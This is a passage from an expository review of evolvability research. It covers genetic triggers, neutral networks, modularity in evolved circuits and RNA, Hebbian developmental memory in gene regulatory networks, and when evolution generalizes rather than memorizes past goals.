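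A more precise test would change only how the inputs are paired. The goal (x XOR w) OR (y XOR z) is G1 with two inputs exchanged, so it has the same parts and should be about as hard to reach from a random population. It is outside the language because it pairs x with w. If the varied history prepared the circuits to pair x with y and w with z, their advantage should disappear on this goal. If it only made them good at building and joining XORs, some of the advantage should remain.

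## What in the genome makes adaptation fast, and what does it cost?

Varying-goal genomes adapt quickly to returning goals because a single mutation at one of a few positions can switch a whole module from one prepared state to another. In circuits, the wiring also confines most of a mutation's effects to one module, which helps with unseen goals by keeping many of the nearby functions inside the goal language. Parter and colleagues measured both features. They also found that circuits ready for other goals usually contain more gates than the present goal requires, and that these circuits quickly lose their readiness if the goal stops changing and selection favors small circuits.

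### Positions that act as switches

Parter and colleagues call such a switch a genetic trigger. To find triggers, they looked for genome positions whose content changes along with the goal. If X is the content of a position and T is the current goal, the mutual information between them is

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It equals −Σ p log p, summed over the possible contents of the position, where p is the probability of each. H(X) is the uncertainty about the position's contents when the goal is unknown, and H(X|T) is the average uncertainty that remains once the goal is known. The difference is how much knowing the goal reduces that uncertainty on average.

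Suppose two goals, G1 and G2, are each current half of the time. One position holds a 0 in 90 percent of genomes under G1 and a 1 in 90 percent under G2. Over the whole run, 0 and 1 are equally common, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once the goal is known, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. The mutual information is 0 for a position that always holds a 1, because there is no uncertainty to remove, and for a position that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 under both goals, because knowing the goal doesn't help to predict it.

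In one evolved circuit, two of the 104 positions stood far above the rest: position 31, the trigger for G2, and position 28, the trigger for G3. If the genome lists the gates in order with eight bits each, both positions belong to the same gate. If positions are also counted from 1, each lies in the address of a different input wire. That would match the 11-gate layout described earlier, in which the last gate's two input wires are the two switches.

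The triggers formed gradually, as the mutual information became concentrated in a few positions while evolution under varying goals went on. In RNA it stayed spread over more positions, but triggers still stood out. They lay inside the module they affected, usually in the stem of a hairpin.

A trigger holds very little information. If G1 is the current goal half of the time and G2 and G3 a quarter of the time each, identifying the current goal takes only 1.5 bits on average, and two perfect triggers can hold all of that information. The memory of past goals is mainly in the rest of the genome, which has evolved so that flipping one bit converts XOR into EQ. The same flip in a circuit evolved under a fixed goal would usually spoil the output.

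A high score shows only that a position varies with the goal. A harmless mutation could score well for a while because it happened to be in the genome that took over after the goal switched. The evidence for RNA is more direct. Parter and colleagues report that a single change at a trigger can turn a closed hairpin into an open loop or back.

The physics of folding suggests how such a small change can do this. Heat makes an RNA molecule move between its most stable structure and others of slightly higher energy. Parter and colleagues examined all structures within 5kT of the most stable one, where kT is the natural unit of thermal energy. A structure at the top of that range is about 150 times rarer than the most stable one. For molecules evolved under varying goals, these alternatives included structures that scored high on past goals, while the alternatives for fixed-goal molecules scored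 significantly lower. A trigger mutation may therefore only need to stabilize a shape that the molecule already sometimes takes. This is a simple case of weak regulatory linkage, because the mutation selects a response that the rest of the sequence already specifies.

### The edge of a neutral network

Many genotypes can produce the same phenotype. Those connected through a series of single mutations, without a change in phenotype along the way, form a neutral network. A genotype deep inside the network has many neighbors in the network, so most mutations leave its phenotype unchanged. At the edge, more mutations change the phenotype.

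Under a constant goal, populations drift toward the interior of the neutral network. Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen explain why in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*. All genotypes on the network have the same fitness, but those with more neutral neighbors lose fewer offspring to harmful mutations, so their descendants accumulate. In a large population, the average number of neutral neighbors approaches the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which genotypes are neighbors. They checked this on a network of 51,028 RNA sequences, each 18 nucleotides long with 54 possible single mutants. The average sequence on the network had 12.0 neutral neighbors, but evolving populations settled at the predicted average of about 15.7. The effect depends on having enough mutants per generation, and it reached full strength when population size times mutation rate was about 500. In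 the runs of Parter and colleagues, this product was 350 for RNA and 3,500 for circuits. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) supports the same prediction with experiments on proteins.

Parter and colleagues found that their fixed-goal populations behaved this way. Varying-goal populations instead seemed to be at the edge of the network for the current goal, on the side closest to the networks for past goals.

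Meyers, Ancel and Lachmann (2005), in *Evolution of Genetic Potential*, had already shown such an outcome in a model small enough to follow completely. Five variants of one gene form a ring, and each can mutate only into its two neighbors. Three adjacent variants produce phenotype A, the next an intermediate phenotype, and the last phenotype B. When the environment always favors A, the middle A variant makes up 41 percent of the population and the outer two 29 percent each. When the environment alternates between favoring A and B at a moderate rate, the population gathers instead at the B variant and the A variant next to it, so a single mutation can switch between the two phenotypes. Faster alternation favors the intermediate phenotype, which does tolerably in both environments. Slower alternation gives the population time to adapt fully to each environment before the next change.

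A rough calculation suggests why the pull toward the interior doesn't undo this in the runs of Parter and colleagues. About half of all offspring in those runs carry a mutation. At that rate, a sequence with 15.7 neutral neighbors in the RNA network above would gain about 6 percent per generation over one with 12, enough to triple its relative share in 20 generations. But when the goal switches, a circuit that meets the new goal can be a million times as likely to reproduce as one that gets only half the outputs right. Each switch therefore favors circuits at the edge far more than the generations since the last switch favored those in the interior.

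Meyers and colleagues found a similar balance in a second model, of the 64 codons, the three-letter units of the genetic code. With a mutation rate of 0.01, sensitivity to mutation evolved when the environment changed roughly every 1 to 1,000 generations. Parter and colleagues used a mutation rate per position close to 0.01 and changed the goal every 20 generations, well within that range, although the models are too different for a close comparison. Codon populations under steady alternation were also always more sensitive than a settled population ever became after a single change of environment, so populations do not live at the edge of a network only while crossing to another.

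Meyers and colleagues state that this worked because future environments were identical to past ones. Being at the edge nearest a past goal is a form of memory, and it may not help with a goal in another direction.

Changing goals do not always produce this state. *The variability of evolvability* (2025) simulated gene regulatory networks, which are sets of genes that raise or lower one another's activity. Robustness to mutation increased consistently when environments varied, but evolvability depended heavily on which two environments alternated. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), simulated networks with alternating targets evolved a useful sensitivity to mutation without becoming more modular, even when only half of the genes counted toward fitness. Something besides sensitivity must explain the circuits' advantage on unseen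 goals.

### How far the effects of a mutation spread

Facilitated variation theory attributes easier innovation partly to mutations that have large effects on their own module and small effects on others. To test this, Parter and colleagues divided each phenotype into modules. In RNA, these were the hairpins and loops. In circuits, an algorithm grouped gates that had many connections to one another. They then made every possible mutation and measured the fraction of the phenotype that changed, using gate outputs for circuits and the pattern of paired and unpaired nucleotides for RNA.

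| Median effect of a mutation | Fixed goal | Varying goals | Range among sampled solutions to G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits, own module | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0–0.2 |
| Circuits, other modules | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0–0.1 |
| RNA, own module | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.18–0.64 |
| RNA, other modules | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.01–0.19 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the last. In circuits, the main change was in pleiotropy, with a mutation's effect on its own module rising from three to 14 times its effect on other modules. In RNA, where the modules were separate under both regimes, the main change was that mutations had larger effects within their own module, as expected of hairpins that are close to opening.

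The circuit figures are partly another measure of how modular the varying-goal circuits are. The algorithm also had to divide the tangled fixed-goal circuits into groups, and those groups share many wires, so effects were bound to spread between them. But the figures show how modular wiring changes the effects a mutation can have.

This matters for unseen goals. Suppose one group of gates reads x and y and outputs a single bit, a second group does the same for w and z, and a third combines the two bits. Rewiring inside the first group can only replace one function of x and y with another, so the circuit's output still has the form f(g(x,y), h(w,z)). Only a wire that crosses between groups can take the circuit out of the goal language, whereas many more wires can do so in a tangled circuit.

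Parter and colleagues looked for this difference in 40 simulations of each kind. The varying goals alternated between G1 and (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z). For the best circuit in each population, they counted the new functions in its mutational neighborhood (the phenotypes one mutation away) and calculated what share were decomposable, meaning that they had the form above. The share was higher for varying-goal circuits, so random mutation in them was already biased toward the goal language before selection for any new goal began.

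They did not find this enrichment in RNA. In the tests with novel modules, too, circuits gained from a varied history and RNA molecules did not. Two systems are too few to establish the cause, but the match suggests that a bias toward the language helps with unfamiliar parts, and that independent triggers are enough to recombine familiar ones.

### Why the populations became less diverse

The theory also predicts that populations should hold more genetic variation under varying goals than under a fixed one. If fewer mutations are lethal, more of them survive in the population, which then has more material from which to adapt. In the simulations, however, genetic variance was lower under varying goals.

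Parter and colleagues measured variance by calculating the entropy of each position across the population, given the current goal, and adding up the results. For RNA they used logarithms to base 4, so a position scores 1 if all four nucleotides are equally common and 0 if every molecule has the same one. The sum is an approximation because it ignores dependence between positions. This measure of variance fell as they included more goals in the run.

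When RNA molecules evolved under a fixed goal that included an open loop, the nucleotides in the loop varied widely, because they only had to avoid pairing, which most sequences do easily. In another set of runs, the goal alternated between this loop and a hairpin at the same positions, 7 to 26. The loop had the same shape whenever it was the goal, but its sequence varied much less, because a single mutation had to be able to turn it into a stem.

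Counting sequences shows roughly how strict that requirement is. If the hairpin has eight pairs and a loop of four nucleotides, it fills all 20 positions. Of the 16 ordered combinations of two nucleotides, six can pair (A with U, G with C and G with U, in either order). In a random sequence, the chance that exactly seven of the eight pairs match is 8 × (10/16) × (6/16)⁷, or about 0.5 percent. So about one sequence in 200 is a single change away from having every pair in place. Fewer still would be suitable, because many of these would already fold into a hairpin with one mismatch in the stem instead of staying open.

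The low variance also fits where the two kinds of population lie on their neutral networks. Many sites in a robust genome can change without affecting the phenotype, and these sites diverge between individuals. A genome that stores information about past goals has fewer sites free to vary.

Parter and colleagues conclude that fast adaptation in their runs came from the variation each individual could produce by mutation, not from diversity within the population. That conclusion depends on having one population that faces one goal at a time. Kashtan and colleagues (2009) placed four subpopulations in separate localities with different modular goals, allowed migration between them, and wiped out one subpopulation at regular intervals. Genomes from different localities differed at about 20 percent of their positions, and the most variable positions tended to belong to the gates that switched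 a module between XOR and EQ. When a locality became empty, an immigrant with an EQ module for x and y could recombine with another that had an EQ module for w and z. This typically produced a circuit for (x EQ y) AND (w EQ z) in one generation, whereas populations without recombination needed two or three. Diversity can therefore speed adaptation when different localities preserve different modules.

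### A measure of facilitated variation

To follow readiness over time, Parter and colleagues defined a single number that combines how many useful phenotypes lie one mutation away with how different they are from the present one:

FV = (N_useful × d_useful) / (N_non-useful × d_non-useful)

N_useful is the number of one-mutation neighbors whose phenotype is useful and differs from the current one, and d_useful is their mean phenotypic distance from the current phenotype. The denominator has the same two quantities for non-useful neighbors. A circuit's phenotype is useful if its function is decomposable and not trivial (a constant output, for example, is trivial). An RNA's phenotype is useful if its structure keeps independent modules in the same places. Neighbors with an unchanged phenotype count in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

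For example, a circuit might have 104 neighbors, of which 64 compute the same function, 10 are useful at a mean distance of 0.5, and 30 are non-useful at a mean distance of 0.25. The measure is (10 × 0.5)/(30 × 0.25), or about 0.67. If further evolution makes half of the non-useful mutations neutral, the measure doubles to 1.33, although the circuit has gained no useful neighbors.

The measure rose over the generations under both regimes, but significantly more under varying goals. Parter and colleagues attribute the rise under a fixed goal to growing robustness, which removes harmful neighbors, as in the example. Growing robustness cannot explain the larger rise under varying goals, because those populations were less robust.

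However, the measure does not separate memory from generalization. A phenotype counts as novel if it differs from the current one, so a past goal one mutation away raises the score as much as a function the population has never met. A high score indicates that mutations tend to stay within the language, but only tests with unseen goals can show how much this helps the population adapt to them.

### The price of staying ready

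Parter and colleagues found that readiness to adapt could disappear within a few tens of generations, although it had taken thousands to evolve. They took populations that had evolved under varying goals and solved G1 perfectly, then kept G1 as the goal. They also subtracted 0.2 from a circuit's fitness for each gate beyond ten. In 30 experiments, the measure of facilitated variation fell rapidly among the 500 fittest circuits of each population.

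Being ready for new goals takes extra gates, because a circuit with separate modules usually needs more gates than one that uses the same gates for several parts of the calculation. In the study by Kashtan and colleagues, the modular circuits that evolved for (x EQ y) AND (w EQ z) had 12 gates, while the smallest circuits for that goal have 11 and are not modular. Once the goal stops changing, the extra gate brings no benefit.

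Parter and colleagues say that even slight selection for small size causes the collapse, but the penalty they used was large. The loss of 0.2 per extra gate is greater than the loss from three wrong rows in a 16-row truth table. If selection was as strong as in the 2009 circuit study, each extra gate cut a circuit's chance of reproducing about 400-fold, and a smaller circuit would take over almost as soon as it appeared. The experiment shows that readiness does not prevent smaller circuits from taking over, but it does not show how long readiness would last if the penalty were small.

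Under the 2009 study's milder penalty of 0.05 per gate, one extra gate divided that chance by about 4.5. Modular circuits still persisted as long as local extinctions kept opening places with different goals. Without extinctions, each subpopulation in effect faced one fixed goal, and compact nonmodular circuits evolved.

A penalty on size is probably not the only threat to modularity. Kashtan and colleagues point out in their matrix-model paper that nonmodular solutions vastly outnumber modular ones, and that simulations usually drift away from a modular design even when they start with one. This happens because so many possible changes connect one module to another that some of them almost always raise fitness. The effect of a penalty also depends on what it penalizes. The networks that Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved under a penalty on connections became more modular. Sharing a gate between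 two modules reduces the number of gates, but it requires wires between the modules.

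## How can selection in the present record past regularities?

Selection can record past regularities by changing the connections between genes. A connection that makes two traits develop together raises fitness when the current goal favors both, and it can stay in the genome after the goal changes. Watson, Wagner and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and "Developmental Memory"*, showed that selection changes these connections the same way a simple form of learning changes those in a neural network. They also found that a record of past goals can form without the competition between genomes seen in the circuit experiments.

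### The developmental model

The genotype in their model has two parts. A vector G (unrelated to the goals labeled G1 and G2) gives the activity of each gene in the embryo. A matrix B holds the regulatory weights, where b_ij is the effect of gene j on gene i. The phenotype P starts out equal to G, and development repeatedly updates it:

P(t+1) = P(t) + tanh(B P(t)) − 0.2 P(t)

The middle term is regulation, and the tanh function keeps its effect on each gene between −1 and 1. The last term is decay, which removes a fifth of each gene's activity per step. Kounios and colleagues later used the same model and treated the phenotype after ten steps as the adult phenotype. The goal is a list S of desired signs, +1 or −1 for each trait. Fitness is the sum of s_i p_i over all traits, written S·P, so a trait with the right sign adds more to fitness the larger its magnitude.

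Under this formula, selection can favor changes to the weights even when every gene in the embryo already has the right sign. Values in G stay between −1 and 1, and without regulation, ten steps of decay shrink them to about 11 percent of their starting size. Strong regulation can raise the same trait to about 4.6. If fitness stopped rising once a trait reached a set size, the weights would contribute less, but they could still protect the trait from disturbance. A related paper, *Associative memory in gene regulation networks*, emphasizes this protection and reports that the connections selection favors make the current phenotype more robust to environmental variation.

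### From fitness to Hebb's rule

To see how selection acts on a single weight, we can reduce development to one step and leave out tanh and decay. Then P = (I + B)G, where the identity matrix I passes G on unchanged. Each trait is its gene's own activity plus the regulation it receives:

p_i = g_i + Σ_j b_ij g_j

Fitness is therefore

S·P = Σ_i s_i g_i + Σ_i Σ_j s_i b_ij g_j

The weight b_ij appears in only one term, so raising it by a small amount ε changes fitness by ε s_i g_j, where s_i is the direction in which selection favors changing trait i and g_j is the activity of the regulating gene. When gene j is active, a stronger positive connection from j to i raises fitness if selection favors a higher value of trait i, and a negative connection raises it if selection favors a lower value.

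Once G has evolved to match the target, g_j equals s_j and the gain becomes ε s_i s_j. Selection then raises the weight between two traits if the goal gives them the same sign, and lowers it if the signs are opposite. This is Hebb's rule, popularly summarized as "neurons that fire together wire together."

Selection and Hebb's rule agree only when the phenotype already matches the goal. Hebb's rule changes a weight in proportion to g_i g_j, the product of the two units' present activities, whether or not that activity is useful. Selection changes it in proportion to s_i g_j, where s_i depends on what the goal rewards. In *Evolutionary Connectionism*, Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) describe this as the difference between reinforcement learning, which strengthens combinations that are rewarded, and Hebbian learning, which strengthens combinations that occur often. They point out that the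 difference disappears once the current output is the best achievable.

### What the weights store

When the goal alternates, each weight accumulates the average of s_i s_j over the goals. An independent replication, *Reimplementation of "The Evolution of Phenotypic Correlations and Developmental Memory"*, repeated an experiment with two targets of eight traits each:

| Trait | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
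|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First target | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + |
| Second target | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | − |

Traits 1, 4 and 7 have the same sign in both targets, and the other five reverse. If two traits are in the same group, the product of their signs is the same under both targets, so the weight between them keeps growing. If they are in different groups, the product is +1 under one target and −1 under the other, so the weight averages zero. The network develops two modules, one for each group.

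If each module settles into either its stored pattern or the exact reverse, the network can produce four adult phenotypes: the two targets and their mirror images. The mirror images appear because the weights store only the relations between traits, and reversing every trait's sign leaves all the products s_i s_j unchanged.

The one-step model shows how selection records past regularities, but retrieving them during development depends on the tanh function. In a linear network, an embryo halfway between two others develops into an adult halfway between their adult forms. According to the reimplementation, such a network tends to produce an average of the past targets, even if that average has low fitness. Because tanh levels off, repeated steps of development can instead push an ambiguous embryo toward one of the stored patterns.

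### Why the weights must change slowly

When the goal switches, G still matches the old target for a while. During that time, the product s_i g_j combines the new target with the old one and has the wrong sign for any two traits that both reverse. If this lag takes up a fraction f of each period, the weights between the reversing traits grow at 1 − 2f times the full rate. A lag of a tenth of the period slows their growth by 20 percent, and a lag of half the period stops it. G therefore has to adapt quickly compared with the time between switches.

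The weights, in contrast, have to change little within one period. If they could adapt fully to the current target, they would lose what they had recorded about earlier ones. In the reimplementation, the target switched every 2,000 generations over a run of 800,000, and B mutated at a fifteenth of the rate of G. Kounios and colleagues justify the difference on the grounds that more sites in the genome affect how active a gene is than affect its regulation by one particular other gene.

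### Why competition between lineages is unnecessary

The simulation contains only one genotype at a time, which represents the whole population. The program mutates it and keeps the mutant only if it is fitter under the current goal. This corresponds to a population in which each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arises. No rival lineage survives to win later by being better prepared. Every change kept in B must therefore raise fitness when it occurs, and the memory is a by-product of these immediate gains.

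Competition can also produce useful correlations. Pavlicev, Cheverud and Wagner analyzed a gene variant that controls how strongly two traits vary together. According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, the variant evolves to make the traits vary together when selection favors both, and in opposite directions when selection favors one and opposes the other. Kounios and colleagues attribute this to short-term competition, in which lineages that adapt faster succeed. In the one-step model, the connection directly raises its carrier's fitness.

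These results don't rule out a role for competition in the circuit experiments of Parter and colleagues. *Evolutionary Connectionism* presents the Hebbian account as a more formal basis for those experiments, but the circuits have no graded weights for selection to strengthen, since a mutation either moves a wire or leaves it where it is. The derivation therefore shows one way a genome can acquire information about past goals, but the circuits' genomes may have acquired it differently.

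### Recall and new combinations

In experiments by Watson and colleagues, evolved networks reproduced several phenotypes that selection had favored in the past. They also developed complete adult phenotypes from partial or corrupted embryos. A network's ability to reproduce past phenotypes is called its developmental memory.

One experiment used portraits of Charles Darwin and Donald Hebb as its two targets. Each had 42 × 42 pixels, so the phenotype had 1,764 traits. In the reimplementation, each gene could interact with only about ten others, so the network used fewer than 1 percent of the 3.1 million possible weights. The target switched 40 times. Afterward, embryos with random values developed into the portraits, and a few correct pixels were enough to produce a particular one. But the memory depended on the choice of targets. When the second portrait was shifted by two pixels, random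 embryos usually developed into the first, and the rare copies of the second were noisy.

In another experiment, each target had a loop or a stalk in each of its four quadrants, which allows 16 combinations. The evolved network produced new combinations of these parts, so it was prepared for new-combination goals. This does not show that it was prepared for novel-module goals.

The averages explain how a network can favor combinations it has never met. Suppose a phenotype has two modules, each with two states, +1 and −1. Selection has favored (+1, +1) half of the time and (−1, +1) and (+1, −1) a quarter of the time each, the same proportions in which the circuits of Parter and colleagues met G1, G2 and G3. The product of the two states averages 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the connections between the modules stay near zero, and the unseen combination (−1, −1) is as easy to produce as the others.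 If the three goals had taken up equal time, the average would have been −1/3, and the connections would have made (−1, −1) harder to produce. They would have done the same to (+1, +1), even though selection had favored it. Learning theorists call it overfitting when a model fits such accidental patterns in past cases.

Switching between the stored phenotypes in this model still requires a mutation in G. *On the evolutionary origin of discrete phenotypic plasticity* describes a network with an added sensor gene whose activity depends on the environment. This gene evolved into a switch that let one genotype produce different phenotypes without mutation. Such phenotypic plasticity responds to the environment within a lifetime, whereas the memory in the 2014 model works across generations.

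### How many phenotypes can a network store?

In *Phenotypes to remember*, Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues (2020) studied storage in a more realistic network, where gene activity cannot be negative. They also made the task harder by requiring each of several embryonic states to develop into its own stable adult state.

They first worked out which weights would achieve this. Let e_j and a_j be 1 if gene j is active in the embryo and the adult, and 0 if it is inactive. For one embryo and its adult, the weight from gene j to gene i should be proportional to

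(2a_i − 1)(a_j + e_j)

The first factor is +1 if gene i should be active in the adult and −1 if it should not, like s_i in the one-step model. Multiplying it by e_j gives the one-step result, and multiplying it by a_j gives the connections that keep the adult stable. For several pairs of embryo and adult, the rule averages the weights. If gene j is inactive in both states of every pair, its outgoing weights have no effect and can drift.

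Szilágyi and colleagues then evolved populations of 100 individuals, each with 100 genes, in three environments that alternated at random. Averaged over 300 runs, the evolved weights had the signs the rule predicts. The main exception was that most genes evolved to inhibit themselves, perhaps because this prevents excessive activity.

To measure capacity, Szilágyi and colleagues built networks directly from the rule and counted how many embryos could develop into adults that correlated at 0.95 with the intended ones. Capacity rose linearly with the number of genes. Each additional 100 genes allowed 2.4 to 5.9 more pathways from embryo to adult, with the most when few genes were active in each state, because the states then conflicted less. The usual formula for associative neural networks gives 13.8 patterns per 100 units, but they warn against comparing the figures directly, because those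 networks have an easier task and the definitions of capacity differ.

The reimplementation tested capacity in evolved networks on a small scale. In networks with 16 traits, 96 percent of random embryos developed into a past target or its mirror image after evolution under three targets, but only 2 percent did after four. Each setting had only three runs, and the results were uneven, since networks with just 10 traits still reached 96 percent after five targets.

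The number of unrelated phenotypes a network can memorize grows linearly with its number of genes. At the rates Szilágyi and colleagues reported, memorizing 16 of them would take several hundred genes. Four modules with two states each also give 16 phenotypes, but the network needs to store only the relations within each module. Storing only these relations takes less capacity and also lets the network produce combinations of module states it has never encountered.

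Szilágyi and colleagues also tested how well the memories withstood damage. Development usually still reached the right adult from an altered embryo. It was moderately robust to random changes in all the weights and least robust to the loss of connections. Evolved networks tolerated lost connections less well than constructed ones because their regulation was less evenly spread over the weights. In every test, performance fell slowly at first and then sharply, and networks that stored more pathways were more fragile.

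Szilágyi and colleagues suggest that such memory could help explain bursts of new species, such as the roughly 700 cichlid fishes that evolved in Lake Victoria within 15,000 years. Some of their forms may have reappeared from the lake fishes' river ancestors. The review *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* describes another possible case. In the laboratory, researchers can induce several species of *Pheidole* ants to produce a caste of very large soldiers, apparently after 45 to 60 million years without one. Both cases are compatible with developmental memory, but neither shows that Hebbian changes to regulatory weights produced it. Even if they did, the return of an old form would be evidence only of memory, not of an ability to meet new goals.

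### Finding peaks that a direct search misses

Stored correlations can also help a population find better solutions to a problem it has met many times. Kounios and colleagues showed this on rugged fitness landscapes, which have many local maxima, or peaks. They made fitness depend on pairs of traits:

w = Σ_i Σ_j c_ij p_i p_j

A positive c_ij means that fitness is higher when traits i and j have the same sign, and a negative c_ij means that it is higher when they have opposite signs.

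In one set of experiments, the phenotype was an image of 10 × 10 black or white pixels, and the constraints applied only to neighboring pixels. Of about 10³⁰ possible images, only a picture of concentric squares and its negative satisfied every constraint. A typical local peak had patches of the picture next to patches of its negative, with violated constraints along the borders. Removing these violations required flipping a whole patch, but flipping single pixels usually lowered fitness.

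Each episode of evolution started from a random G, as if the traits had drifted without selection. G evolved for 5,000 generations, and the program then changed each weight slightly if doing so raised fitness. After 1,600 episodes, evolution with the resulting network reached one of the two best images from all 1,000 random starting points. When each gene controlled only its own pixel, evolution reached neither image in 1,000 attempts.

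Hebbian averaging explains the improvement. Suppose two neighboring pixels have the right relation at 90 percent of the local peaks. The average of their product is then 0.8 times its full value. For two distant pixels whose relation is right about half the time, the average is close to zero. So the evolved weights first came to resemble the constraints between neighbors, and only later linked distant pixels. With such weights, a mutation in one gene can change many pixels together, which lets evolution leave peaks where it would get stuck if it could only change one pixel at a time.

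In a second set of experiments, the constraints between 40 traits were random, and in general no phenotype could satisfy them all. Evolved networks had a smaller advantage here. The direct map could also find the best peaks, but less reliably.

The problem stayed the same throughout, so these experiments tested whether evolution could find unseen solutions to a known goal. The perfect score on the concentric squares partly reflects memory, because evolution had already reached the best images in the later episodes. The earlier episodes provide better evidence of generalization. Kounios and colleagues found that the set of embryos that developed into the best image grew even before evolution first found that image.

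### Is this learning?

In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), Watson and Szathmáry argued that formal links between evolution and learning might help explain evolvability, how ecosystems are organized and how new kinds of individuals, such as multicellular organisms, originate. The University of Southampton's press notice, *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (2016), presented the research as showing that evolution can learn from previous experience.

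Whether evolution counts as learning depends partly on the definition. *Evolutionary Connectionism* defines a learning system as one that improves at a task with experience, which requires neither intention nor foresight. Under this definition, even ordinary adaptation to one goal might count. The comparison with learning is more informative when a system improves a model of good solutions as well as the solutions themselves. In the 2014 model, G holds the current solution and B holds the relations common to past ones. This separation allows past selection to affect how the population responds to an unseen goal.

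Livnat and Papadimitriou responded in *Evolution and Learning* (2016) with a variant of Hebb's slogan, "used together, fused together", about gene fusion and the mechanisms of mutation. In a longer 2017 paper, Livnat argued that mechanisms within the organism drive mutation and cause genes used together to fuse. He also argued that evolution under selection for performance simplifies existing adaptations and so creates elements that can serve in new contexts. Watson and Szathmáry answered their critics in *A Reply to Responses* (2016).

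These accounts differ in how past use affects the genome. In the Hebbian derivation, mutations to the weights can be random because selection supplies the direction. In Livnat's account, the mutations reflect which genes work together. Both processes could operate at once. *Genetic codes optimized as a traveling salesman problem* pairs the rule that "genes that are selected together wire together" with "genes that function together junction together". It suggests bacterial operons, groups of adjacent genes that a cell transcribes together, as a physical example of Hebb's rule. But an operon could result from random rearrangements that selection kept or from mutations that tend to join genes that work together. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure how often the rearrangements arise before selection acts on them.

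Another objection is that earlier models borrowed assumptions from artificial neural networks that do not suit natural gene networks, such as negative gene activity. Brun-Usan, Thies and Watson (2020) acknowledge this in *How to fit in*. The results of Szilágyi and colleagues suggest that the central idea holds without negative activity, since the gain from a connection still depends on the regulator's activity and on what selection favors in the regulated gene. But the match with Hebb's original rule is no longer exact. The effect of gene j on gene i can now differ from the effect of i on j, and many weights are free to drift.

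Some researchers extend the comparison beyond natural selection. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes particles joined by springs that weaken slightly under stress, and argues that this system also comes to reflect the forces acting on it. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) proposes that such processes can produce adaptations in gene networks, metabolism and ecosystems, and that selection may sometimes only preserve these adaptations. Selection has a larger role in the 2014 model, because a change to a weight spreads only if it raises fitness.

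## When does evolution generalize instead of memorizing?

Evolution generalizes when selection strengthens the relations between traits that hold throughout a family of goals, and not those that happened to hold in the few goals a population has met. Both kinds can raise fitness at the time, so selection tends to strengthen both. Kouvaris and colleagues tested which conditions help selection keep only the relations that hold throughout the family. In their simulations, gene networks mostly reproduced past targets unless regulatory connections carried a fitness penalty. With the right penalty, a network produced every phenotype in the family. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, argues that networks with more regulatory parameters generalize better, which seems to be the opposite conclusion.

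### A family of eight phenotypes

Kouvaris and colleagues used the developmental model of Watson and colleagues, with its embryonic gene activities G and regulatory weights B. The phenotype has 16 traits in four modules of four, and each module has two useful states with opposite signs. In one module, ++−− stands for a pair of forewings and −−++ for their absence. The other modules control the antennae, hindwings and tail, so Kouvaris and colleagues draw each phenotype as an insect.

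Four modules with two states each allow 16 phenotypes. As before, a network that can produce one phenotype can also produce its mirror image. Counting each pair once leaves a class of eight, in which the last module always has the same state and the other three vary.

*How evolution learns to evolve* (Kouvaris, 2018), the thesis that includes this study, lists the three target phenotypes. If A and B are the two states of each module, the targets were AAAA, ABBA and BBAA. Selection never favored the other five members of the class, but each combines module states that did occur in the targets. The experiments therefore test new-combination goals but not goals with novel modules.

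Sixteen traits, each with two possible signs, allow 2¹⁶ (65,536) patterns. The paper also gives the number as 2¹² (4,096), which is how many patterns remain if the last module stays fixed.

To find out what a network had learned, Kouvaris and colleagues kept its weights, replaced G with 5,000 random embryos, and counted the adults that developed. A network that had only memorized would turn almost every embryo into one of the three past targets, while a network that had generalized perfectly would produce all eight phenotypes equally often. They measured the mismatch as

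χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

where O is the observed frequency of a phenotype and E the expected one. The training error compares the adults with the three past targets, and the test error compares them with the whole class.

### How often the goal changes

The first experiments varied only the time between changes of target. Each run lasted 24 million generations.

| Time between switches | What random embryos developed into |
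|---|---|
| 2 generations | A single phenotype that matched none of the three targets |
| 40,000 generations | Mostly the three targets, and less often three of the five unseen phenotypes |
| 2 million generations | The first two targets |
| 4 million generations | The first target only |

When the target switched every two generations, G could not adapt to one target before the next replaced it. Evolution instead produced a compromise phenotype, ABAA, in which each module had its most common state among the three targets. ABAA happens to be one of the five unseen phenotypes, but a network that can produce only ABAA has not generalized.

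When targets switched very slowly, the weights had time to adapt fully to the first one. Later targets then failed to replace it, probably because almost every embryo already developed into the same adult, so small mutations changed little and selection had little variation to act on. Kouvaris and colleagues call the failures at both extremes of switching speed underfitting, since these networks did not even learn the targets they had evolved under.

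The useful intervals were much longer than the 20 generations used in the circuit experiments, partly because each mutation changed a weight by less than 0.00003. A wide range of intermediate intervals produced both developmental memory and some new combinations, but no interval produced the whole class.

### Why memorizing comes later

Kouvaris and colleagues then fixed the interval at 20,000 generations and followed both errors for 150 rounds of the three targets, or 9 million generations. At first both errors fell, as the network stopped producing phenotypes with broken modules and more of its phenotypes belonged to the class. After about 25 rounds, the network began to overfit. It produced more of the past targets and fewer of the unseen phenotypes, so the training error kept falling while the test error rose.

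The network learns what a module looks like before it learns which modules happened to occur together, because the weights within modules grow faster. Relations within a module hold under all three targets, while each relation between modules reverses under one of them, so the weights between modules grow on average a third as fast as those within them.

If evolution stopped at the right moment, the network would generalize fairly well. Engineers stop training artificial networks early for this reason. Natural selection has no equivalent, because later changes to the weights still raise fitness under the current target.

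### Noise and costly connections

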